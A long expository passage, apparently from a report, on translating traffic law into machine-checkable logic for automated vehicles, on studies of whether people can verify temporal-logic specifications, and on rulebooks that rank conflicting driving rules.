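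The 62.9% depends heavily on the parameters. The team assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. If both cars are doing 108 km/h, the required gap is only about 11 metres, while the German rule of thumb gives 54. Few people could react in 0.3 seconds, though a machine might. With a reaction time of 1 second, the gap would be 32 metres, and more of the recorded drivers would presumably have failed. Even under the paper's lenient parameters, a driver who approaches slower traffic too fast breaks the rule. For example, a car doing 130 km/h behind a truck doing 90 needs a gap of about 46 metres.

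Esterle and colleagues did use a reaction time of 1 second, and reported more violations than an earlier study that left reaction time out. In their recordings of a German merging area, drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time, compared with about 4% in a Chinese one. These figures are shares of driving time, so they can't be compared with the Munich figures, which are shares of vehicles. About one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

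Researchers can also test the formulas against recordings. Esterle's group found errors in its predicates this way and noted that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula was wrong.

### Who can read the result

Temporal logic works well for automated checking, but mistakes in it are easy to miss. The Munich paper defines a car as braking unnecessarily when the statement "if the car is slowing down, then one of two conditions holds" is true. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the definition as printed counts every car travelling at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. The team presumably meant "and", and their software can't have used the printed version, since 94.9% of vehicles passed. A lawyer would be unlikely to notice the mistake. The team expected lawyers to check the ordinary-language version from the second step instead,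 which leaves the last two steps to engineers.

*Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, by Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues at the University of Warwick, proposes a restricted form of English built from words such as IF, MUST and UNLESS, with standard terms for roads and manoeuvres. They intend software to translate it into symbolic logic later. They tried it on three rules from the Highway Code and one from the Vienna Convention, but did not test it with readers. Their version of the overtaking rule is easy to follow, but it still requires the road to be "Clear Ahead" and the gap to be "Suitable". The grammar accepts both "sufficient" and "greater than 10m" as a distance, but software can check only the second as it stands. Irvine and colleagues also warn that nobody can verify a duty to "be aware that" something is the case.

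*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022), from the University of Manchester, translates the Highway Code into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. The researchers analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand and wrote 313 Prolog rules. The car sends the program a list of facts about its situation and its intentions. The program returns every action whose conditions match, labelled "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice.

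Both groups translated the Highway Code's rules on fog lights, and both changed the meaning. The Code says drivers must not use fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced, in which case they "may" use them. The Manchester program turns this permission into advice by returning "should". The Warwick version turns it into a duty, saying that drivers MUST turn them on. Its ban on turning them on also applies only when fog is present, so it doesn't cover a clear night. Anyone who knows the Highway Code can spot the change from "may" to "MUST" in the Warwick text, which is a good argument for writing rules in English.

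In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner combine the two approaches by writing rules in Logical English, a controlled form of English that software converts into Prolog. Their stop sign rule begins "a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction" and then lists the conditions, the last of which is that no exception applies to the vehicle. Separate clauses define the exceptions, such as one for emergency vehicles. This structure is close to how lawyers already draft, and it lets an author add an exception without changing the main rule.

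FORVIA HELLA, a German supplier of car lighting and electronics, has worked on machine-readable traffic law with Oxford Semantic Technologies, which makes an engine called RDFox. RDFox applies if–then rules to a database of facts and can show which rules and facts led to a conclusion. That would help a reviewer find out why a car stopped, but not whether the rule applied was a correct reading of the law. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the rules, their legal sources, and test results on real traffic.

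### What resists translation

Maierhofer and her co-authors argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases without much evidence of what happened. An automated vehicle records the scene around it, so its rules can be more exact. Their explanation is probably partly right, but vague wording also lets a rule cover unforeseen situations.

The Munich rule on braking shows how an exact version of a traffic law can fail. If there is no vehicle ahead in the lane, any braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. The definition covers only other vehicles, so a driver who brakes firmly for a deer or a fallen ladder breaks the rule.

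"Considerate" is harder still. The Manchester program returns the legal duty of consideration as a "must" but doesn't define it. In a simple simulation, Collenette and colleagues ran one car that followed all the program's advice and another that obeyed only the "musts". The second car turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers judged that it was, strictly speaking, driving legally, but they would still have failed it in a driving test. Calling this legal seems generous, since the car had ignored the legal duty of consideration, which it had no way to act on without a definition.

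Exceptions can change a rule in unexpected ways. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke added an exception to the German red-light rule for letting an ambulance through. Their formula requires a car at a red light either to stop before the line or, if a priority vehicle is behind it, to cross the line. Because either option satisfies the formula, a car may stay put and block the ambulance. The formula also doesn't require the car to check that the junction is clear before it moves.

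Some rules conflict in the law itself. Where a lane ends, the StVO requires drivers to merge alternately, which is known as the zip rule. It also gives traffic on the main carriageway right of way, and doesn't say that the zip rule is an exception. According to Esterle's group, courts have held that a merging driver may not force their way in, and often divide the blame after a crash. These rulings settle liability but don't establish which driver should go first. Engineers can rank the rules by priority, but they then need to justify the order.

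Duties that depend on another person's intentions are the hardest to translate. On a German motorway, a driver should not move into the right-hand lane when a car ahead is about to join from the slip road. The Munich formula can't refer to the other driver's plans, so it counts a car as about to join if that car eventually joins. Software checking a recording can look ahead to see whether this happens, but a planner has to predict it, and whether the planner's choice was lawful depends on what the other driver then does. The formula also puts no time limit on "eventually". Over a long drive, it would penalise a car for moving right many minutes after the other one had joined, though this hardly matters in clips of a few seconds.

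### Drafts by language models

Translating traffic law by hand is slow, and each change in the law requires more translation. Researchers therefore use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write the first draft. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), an early system of this kind, TR2MTL, used OpenAI models to translate German and Vienna Convention rules into temporal logic.

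Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested a more structured method on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They instructed GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to work in four stages:

1. Identify who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it.
2. Describe the whole scene, including what the rule leaves unsaid, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
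3. Convert this into Prolog and explain the conversion.
4. Set out the rule, the scene, the code and the explanation in a standard format.

Human graders marked 15 of the four-stage method's 20 translations correct. When the model instead received 19 worked examples and translated directly, it got 12 right, or 11 if the rules were first put into a simplified English. The difference between 15 and 12 could easily be luck, because the four-stage method and direct translation from ordinary English got different marks on only five rules, and the four-stage method was correct on four of them.

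All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They also failed on a ruling that a pedestrian may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane, which concerns what a person may assume rather than what a driver must do. The model tended to turn vague terms into predicates, such as "safe_distance", and leave them undefined. Zin and colleagues conclude that experts are still essential to check whether the result is legally sound.

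*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* describes a system that works out a car's duties in a given scene from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. The system first matches each provision to standard descriptions of road scenes, because without this step a model tends to apply far too many provisions. Compared with duties written by hand, the output scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The score measures overlap in wording, so a high score doesn't rule out a serious legal error. For example, "yield to oncoming traffic" and "do not yield to oncoming traffic" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

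The same team built a monitor from these duties and ran it on 20 automated vehicles at a national competition in China, in scenes designed to provoke violations. It flagged 85% of the vehicles for illegally crossing or straddling lane markings, and more than half for failing to give way. Experts confirmed these findings. This is stronger evidence than the word scores, although it covers only 15 scenes.

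Most laws have no hand-made translation into logic to compare a draft with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a draft without one. A model turns a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. A solver, which is a program that decides questions of logic, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the step that went wrong and redoes it. The paper tests this method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On a separate measure of lost or altered meaning, rules that failed the check scored 1.4 to 2.5 times worse than rules that passed.

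A translation can pass this check and still be wrong, as Amrollahi and colleagues stress. Suppose the first step turns "may use fog lights" into "must use fog lights". The English version and the second formula will then also contain "must", so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. Someone still has to compare the result with the original law. People also had to draft and correct the vocabulary that the formulas use. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the check would still miss any that appear in both formulas.

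Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, have a model propose the rules. "Neuro-symbolic" means the system combines a neural network with explicit logic. A person states a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, along with legal and safety principles. The model lists conditions for reaching it, merges duplicates, translates the conditions into logic, and judges which are necessary and which are sufficient. A second component is then meant to check the rules for contradictions and safety.

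The experiment covered only the first component, in two scenarios with the small model GPT-4o mini, and produced no accuracy figure. The published examples are discouraging. In one, the model translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" into a rule that if traffic isn't dense, the distances in front and behind are safe. That rule is false when two cars travel bumper to bumper on an otherwise empty road, yet Rehan and colleagues present the translation as preserving the original meaning. A check for contradictions might miss the error, because a false rule can be consistent with all the others.

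### Who settles a disputed reading

None of these translations has legal force. If an engineer and a police officer disagree about what the StVO requires, a court decides, usually after something has gone wrong and only for the case before it. The court that set 10 km/h for trucks did not have planners in mind, and no court has to accept the engineers' decision to extend the figure to cars. For the conflict over merging, however, Esterle's group wants lawmakers to amend the regulations.

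Sartor and Wyner include this authority in their design. When a camera reports a violation, the car sends its reasons to a "validator", which stands in for a police officer or judge and decides whether to impose a penalty. This review matters because their rules let a car excuse its own violations. One clause exempts any vehicle that has a justification, and as printed, any justification qualifies, including being in a hurry. The validator can reject the excuse only after the car has driven past the stop sign.

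A government could also approve an official translation in advance. The Manchester researchers argue that governments will have to lead certification, and Manas and colleagues mention a proposal for a machine-readable Digital Highway Code. Lawyers would need to take part from the start. The Munich team consulted some, while Esterle's group left verification by legal experts to future work.

In the meantime, researchers borrow legal interpretations from one another. *SanDRA* takes its definition of a safe distance from the Munich paper, and Rehan's team gave their model legal principles drawn from Esterle's rules, with additions by ChatGPT. One group's reading of the law can therefore spread to other projects before any court or regulator has considered it.

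## An experiment on whether people can check a formal specification

To approve a traffic rule written in temporal logic, someone has to read the formula and decide whether it permits anything dangerous. Researchers often assume that people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found 25 papers from the previous decade that described temporal logic as interpretable by humans. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

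The three researchers therefore ran their own test, reported in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (STL stands for signal temporal logic). They recruited 62 adults, mostly from a volunteer pool open to the general public, with some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving facts about them. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods and explained their ratings. After reading the explanations, the researchers lowered some ratings because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Thirteen participants still had a rating of four or five out of five.

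### The task

The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home without running into a red player. Some maps have no red players, and on the others they never move. Each problem showed a map and a specification, which was a set of constraints on blue's movements. Blue might take any route that satisfied the constraints, and the participant had to say whether blue would always win. There were three possible answers:

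- The specification is valid, because every permitted route wins.
- It is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.
- It is invalid, because no route can obey it.

Participants first learned the rules and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each then answered 30 problems drawn at random from a set of 60, half of them valid, and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

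The specifications came in three formats: a raw formula, a version in English words with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. They contained between 17 and 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that this was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

### How well people did

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid. The 45% may slightly understate how well participants could spot faulty specifications, because someone who noticed a fault but chose the wrong kind presumably got no credit.

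Training in formal methods helped only slightly. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in rank. Participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. Education was a significant predictor when Siu and colleagues modeled all the factors together, but not when they tested it alone, so it deserves little weight.

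The format made no significant difference either, although participants preferred the English version. This is discouraging for proposals to write traffic rules in restricted English. English saves readers from looking up symbols, but they still have to imagine every route the words allow. Format can matter for the simpler task of understanding a requirement, which was only part of what Siu's participants had to do. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments, with 216 participants in total, in which people understood ready-made templates for common requirements better than linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL.

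### Affirmation bias

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that let blue lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept a specification whether or not it is valid. They suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

It's easy to make the same mistake with a driving rule. Take a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and this formula:

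G[0,60](pedestrian → F[0,3] stopped)

In English, the rule is that whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing during the next 60 seconds, the car stops within three seconds. This sounds sensible.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph) and a pedestrian is on the crossing 15 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², it stops after about 6 metres and nobody is hurt. If it doesn't brake until it hits the pedestrian 1.5 seconds later, then brakes just as hard, it stops after a total of 2.75 seconds. As long as it stays there, it has complied with the formula, which limits when the car stops but not where. A reviewer who pictures only the first case will approve the rule without noticing that it also allows the second.

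A better version is:

G[0,60](pedestrian → ¬on_crossing) ∧ F[0,60] past_crossing

Now the car must never be on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian, and it must get past within a minute. This rules out the collision, but if someone stands on the crossing for the whole minute, the car can't meet both requirements. This conflict is the third answer in Siu's experiment.

For a certifier, wrongly approving a specification is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. A developer whose sound specification is rejected will object, and someone will review it again. After a wrong approval, engineers build the planner and its runtime checker to satisfy the flawed formula, and later tests may measure compliance with that same formula, in which case the late-braking car would pass.

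The bias also makes an approval less informative. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer approves 70% of sound specifications and 60% of flawed ones. If half of the specifications submitted are flawed, 46% of those approved will be flawed, so the review has achieved very little. A reviewer with a strong affirmation bias would be in roughly this position.

### Making people show their work

Siu's laboratory then tried a teaching method called active learning, in which students work through a problem themselves instead of only reading about it. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people ten problems each in a simpler game. A robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

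Participants in two groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", or one route that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the specification. A control group answered without drawing anything.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
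| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, software feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so people who drew routes spent about twice as long for little or no gain. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. That doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because there were now two possible answers instead of three.

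Participants did about as well on invalid specifications as on valid ones, so the affirmation bias did not reappear. This weakens the case that the bias is general. But Siu and colleagues had found signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed data from an earlier LTL study, and they cite research that found it with Z, another specification language. The bias probably depends on how reviewers are asked to work.

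The routes participants drew show one way reviewers go wrong. On invalid specifications, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the constraints. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes, and took these as evidence that the specification was valid. But three winning routes can't prove that, because a single losing route is enough to make the specification invalid. One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, might do better than experts in logic.

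### From a game to a vehicle

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people, including professional vehicle assessors, can check driving rules written in temporal logic. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how often an approval authority would be right, and Siu and colleagues do not use it as one.

The participants worked alone, with a short tutorial and no software to search for losing routes. A professional would have several advantages over them. In the research on Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Colleagues could also help. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, and any of them can block approval, three reviewers will catch it 78% of the time. That chance is lower if they all stop at the first acceptable example.

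But a real specification is longer, and other road users move. Success is also harder to define, because a vehicle assessor has to decide what careful driving means, while everyone in the experiment already knew what winning meant.

The assessor needs to know the law as well as the logic. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that closely resembles the British street with the stopped van. German regulations say that a driver who moves left to pass an obstacle must let oncoming traffic through. They also forbid crossing a solid line. Translated directly into logic, the two rules make a car wait behind the obstacle for as long as passing it would mean crossing the line. German courts, however, let drivers cross the line to pass a stationary obstacle, though not to overtake a moving vehicle. Someone who understood both formulas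 perfectly would still miss the mistake if they didn't know the case law. Novotná and Libal (2022) found that researchers rarely evaluate their methods for formalising law, and recommend that legal experts evaluate them.

### Which tasks software can take over

People use the word "interpretable" for several tasks that differ in difficulty. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) separated three of them for LTL. Students got 23–24% of answers wrong when translating a formula into English, and researchers got 15% wrong. Writing a formula from an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. The most common mistake was to leave out a G ("always"). Without it, "red_light → stopped" applies only to the first moment of a drive, so a car that sets off on green can run every later red light and still satisfy the formula.

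The third task was to decide whether a single run satisfied a formula. People did better at this, but there is little reason to ask them to do it, since software can check thousands of runs exactly. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that scores simulated robot runs against STL formulas so researchers can pick out the few worth watching. In *ROVER* (2025), a regulator writes the formulas and scores a learned policy's runs without seeing inside the policy. If the worst score is far below the average, the regulator looks for rare but severe failures.

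Predicting a machine's next action is yet another task. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a trained player of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which move it would make in four situations. A computer can follow the branches just as well. The tree's inputs were numbered features with no stated meaning, so participants could predict the move correctly without knowing whether it was good. People often can't predict the next action from a specification, because it permits many different actions.

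Software can also search everything that a specification permits for a bad outcome, if someone has defined that outcome. A model checker is a program that proves facts about all the possible behaviours of a model. Given the crossing formula and the requirement "never hit a pedestrian", it could find the late-braking car. It could also have answered Siu's questions, since winning has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they used winning as a stand-in for goals that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

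Software can show a reviewer examples even when nobody has formalised the goal. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates behaviour satisfying a formula. Its users were writing formulas for dangerous driving scenarios, and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the reviewer to work with formulas. The reviewer labels example runs as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and software works out the specification.

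Examples help most if they include behaviour that the reviewer would not have imagined. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating runs that barely satisfy the formula. For the crossing rule, these would include runs in which the car takes nearly the full three seconds to stop, and in some of them it would hit the pedestrian.

A perfect compliance record also needs checking. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) warns that a learned policy can satisfy its formula with certainty and still provide no real assurance. For example, a car that never meets a pedestrian satisfies the crossing rule. Software can flag such cases by checking whether the rule's "if" condition was ever met.

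The reviewer still has to judge whether the behaviour on the screen is acceptable, and may be inclined to approve it. Siu and colleagues propose showing several versions of a specification and asking which one is valid, so that the reviewer can't simply approve the only one shown. Their follow-up experiment did not test this idea.

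## Ranking rules for when they conflict: rulebooks

A driver behind a stopped van may have to choose between crossing a solid line and passing too close to the van's door. A formula that joins both rules with "and" can't guide the choice, because every way past the van breaks it. Engineers at nuTonomy, a driverless-car developer owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, handled such conflicts on the company's cars by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes their method.

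A planner that follows such a ranking does minimum-violation planning. When it can't obey every rule, it picks the manoeuvre that breaks the least important ones and breaks them as little as possible.

### What a rulebook contains

A rule in this system is a function that takes a complete record of what happened, including the movements of every other road user, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation.

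How a rule measures a violation matters because the car will sometimes have to break the rule. Suppose a rule for a 45 km/h limit returns 1 for any speeding. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down doesn't reduce that number. If the rule instead returns the number of seconds spent above the limit, the car keeps the violation short. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still slows as much as it can.

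A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a priority order. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may have no ranking relative to each other. This is a pre-order, which requires only that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

The order on the rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly. Censi and colleagues prove that this is also a pre-order, so the ranking can't run in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. No outcome is forbidden, since the planner must choose the least terrible option even when every option is terrible.

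### The blocked lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane, which could be the stopped van. They use four rules:

- Blockage: 1 if the obstacle stops the car, otherwise 0.
- Lane keeping: 1 if the car crosses the lane boundary, otherwise 0.
- Clearance: 1 if the car comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance, otherwise 0.
- Path length: the length of the route.

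The rulebook ranks blockage first and path length last. Lane keeping and clearance fall between them and aren't ranked against each other.

| Manoeuvre | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to the van and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | medium |
| Cross the line and leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Squeezing past ranks above stopping because it does worse on path length but better on blockage, which is the higher-ranked rule. Crossing the line also ranks above stopping, because the blockage rule outranks lane keeping too.

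Neither squeezing nor crossing ranks above the other. Squeezing is worse on clearance, crossing is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the only higher rule because both get the car past the van. The paper includes a fourth manoeuvre that swings out further than necessary, and it ranks below the third only because its path is longer.

If lane keeping ranks above clearance, squeezing past is the best option, followed by crossing and then stopping. Swapping the two rules puts crossing first and squeezing past second. The nuTonomy team ran both rankings on the planner for its research car, a Renault Zoe, and got the expected paths.

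Ranking progress differently makes a third manoeuvre the best choice. In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2020) rank clearance first, lane keeping second and reaching the goal quickly last. In a wide lane, the car passes a parked car without breaking either of the first two rules. In a narrow lane it can't, so the best manoeuvre is to stop, and the car waits indefinitely. Collin and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the order and suggest reducing the required clearance at low speed so that the car could creep past.

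The example assumes a law against crossing the line. A British lane-keeping rule should return 0 when the Highway Code's exception for passing stationary vehicles applies. A reviewer who checked only the order of the rules would not notice if that exception were missing.

### Editing the order

Regulators and engineers will want to add to a rulebook after someone has approved it. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit never reverse an existing preference between two outcomes:

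1. ranking two rules that were previously unranked;
2. merging two equally ranked rules into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights;
3. adding a new rule below all the others.

This would let a country publish a base rulebook that cities and manufacturers then extend. But a new rule anywhere else can overturn earlier results. If a crash reveals a missing safety rule, that rule probably belongs near the top, where the theorem doesn't apply and the reviewer has to recheck the old cases.

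Someone also has to fill any gaps in the ranking before the car can drive. The controller in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal. It first looks for a path that obeys every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest group of rules, then the second-lowest, then both together, and so on up the order until it finds a path. Three groups give eight possible combinations, and twelve give 4,096.

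*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) also completes the order before planning. This can always be done without contradicting the original order, and the best option under the complete order is still one that no other option beats under the original. That helps engineers, but completing the order in the blocked-lane example means deciding whether the line or the van's door matters more, and someone at the company will make that decision unless a regulator already has.

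### Ranking or adding up

Planners often use a weighted sum instead, multiplying each violation by a weight and adding the results. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point, forcing an oncoming cyclist to brake adds 30, and the car chooses the option with the lower total. It will stay behind the van if it expects to wait 20 seconds, but pull out in front of the cyclist if it expects to wait 40. Enough small violations can thus outweigh a serious one. Under a ranking that puts the cyclist first, the car waits however long the delay.

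An engineer could raise the cyclist's weight to 10,000, and the sum would then give the same answer as the ranking on any realistic street. But a reviewer would still have to work out how large all the smaller penalties could become together before trusting the weights, whereas they can just read the order of a ranking.

A small survey seems to favour ranking. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, had 21 people vote on pairs of simulated manoeuvres, shown from above, in seven scenes. Ranking safety first, then distance from the target, then path length matched 84.9% of their votes, while an equally weighted sum matched 65.1%.

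But the sum scored lower only because four scenes ended in ties, where path length cancelled out a more important criterion. Giving path length a slightly smaller weight would break all four ties in the ranking's favour and raise the sum to 84.9% as well. None of the scenes made people choose between safety and progress, so the survey can't show which method handles that conflict better. Pohl and colleagues say future scenes should include that conflict.

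Strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a weighted sum. A trivial improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If clearance ranks above lane keeping and the car is still short of the required distance, one more centimetre of clearance justifies going another metre over the line.

### A crowd of drivers

The most detailed test of a rulebook against human opinion comes from Motional, the company that succeeded nuTonomy. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. They recruited 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who all reported having driven at least 20,000 miles in North America. Participants watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

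Experts at the company had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these judgements. The researchers compared it with models that were trained on the judgements and used the same 14 violation scores as inputs. The rulebook couldn't rank 118 pairs, about 7%, so a small decision tree trained on the data ranked those.

| Model | Agreement with the crowd, all pairs | Agreement where over 90% of people chose the same video |
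|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus small decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which makes it hard to read. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the violation scores. The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall preference 84.1% of the time, so none of the models does much worse than a typical person.

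In the last column, where people were nearly unanimous, the rulebook chose a different video from the majority about 13% of the time, roughly twice as often as the random forest. Disagreement among people doesn't explain those mismatches, though it does explain why no rulebook could match everyone in close cases.

In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in the first and another vehicle in the second. The rulebook gives top priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians, so it ranks the second video higher, and 29 of 34 people agreed. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked the first video higher. A reviewer who compared only the overall percentages would have picked the random forest.

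In the other pair of videos, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Staying on the correct side ranks higher in the rulebook, so the close pass counts as the better behavior. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the video in which the car strays onto the wrong side. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it is small enough.

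Wongpiromsarn (2026) builds this idea into the mathematics in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. Each rule gets a threshold, and its score becomes

max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the planner can use the next rule to choose between them. The original rulebook is for evaluating a finished drive, but a planner has to predict a range of futures. "Risk" is one number that summarises the rule violations across those futures.

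The choice of summary can decide whether a plan passes. Suppose a plan keeps its full distance from a cyclist in 95 of 100 predicted futures and falls 0.4 metres short in the other five. The average shortfall is 0.02 metres across all the futures, but 0.4 metres across the worst 5%. With a threshold of 0.1 metres, the plan passes if the rule uses the overall average and fails if it uses the average of the worst 5%. A reviewer of a risk-aware rulebook therefore also has to check the summary and the threshold chosen for every rule.

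The crowd data also have limits. The scenarios took place in sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users didn't react to the car, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

### When people would rather hold course

*ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, tests a larger rulebook on the same 92 scenarios. It sorts 19 rules into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. It ranks the groups instead of single rules to keep the task manageable, because 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders. The rulebook's rankings matched the crowd's on 80.9% of pairs, and on 81.8% after the team tuned values such as clearance distances.

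In one of its failures, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The rulebook counts this as a clearance violation and ranks clearance above driving predictably, so it favors a sudden lane change. Most people preferred the car to hold its course. According to the team, this was because the pedestrians had caused the violation by approaching the car. A clearance rule measures only distance, while people also consider who reduced it.

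The team then let software choose a separate order for each scenario, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top. For the pedestrians, the software moved predictability above clearance. Agreement across the dataset rose to 85–86%. Some of this gain is probably overfitting, because each scenario had only about 18 pairs and the software apparently chose each order using the same judgements it was scored on.

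Changing the order may also be the wrong fix, because in a similar scene where the car had drifted towards the pedestrians, the new order would still favour holding course. The team suggests distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause, which would mean changing the rule instead. That carries its own risk, because people watching a finished video can see that the pedestrians came no closer, but a planner has to act before the outcome is known.

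The wording of a rule can change the explanation for a choice even when it rarely changes the choice itself. In one variant, the team classified nearby vehicles as in front or to the side based on the direction the car was pointing, instead of its future path. The preferred video changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. The two versions could therefore give different reasons for choosing the same manoeuvre.

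### Turning a rulebook into one number

*ScenicRules* compares whole drives using an "error value", which is the sum of the weights of the rules the car broke. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. In the paper's example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a car that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom two scores 9.

Weighting the rules by powers of two preserves their ranking. With four fully ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lower three add up to 7, so breaking all of them carries a smaller penalty than breaking only the top one. But the penalty doesn't reflect how severe a violation is, so hitting a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting one at 50 km/h.

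It also compares violations that the rulebook leaves unranked. In the blocked lane, lane keeping and clearance each have one rule below them, path length, so each has a weight of 2. Squeezing past and crossing the line get the same error value, even though the rulebook does not rank them as equally bad.

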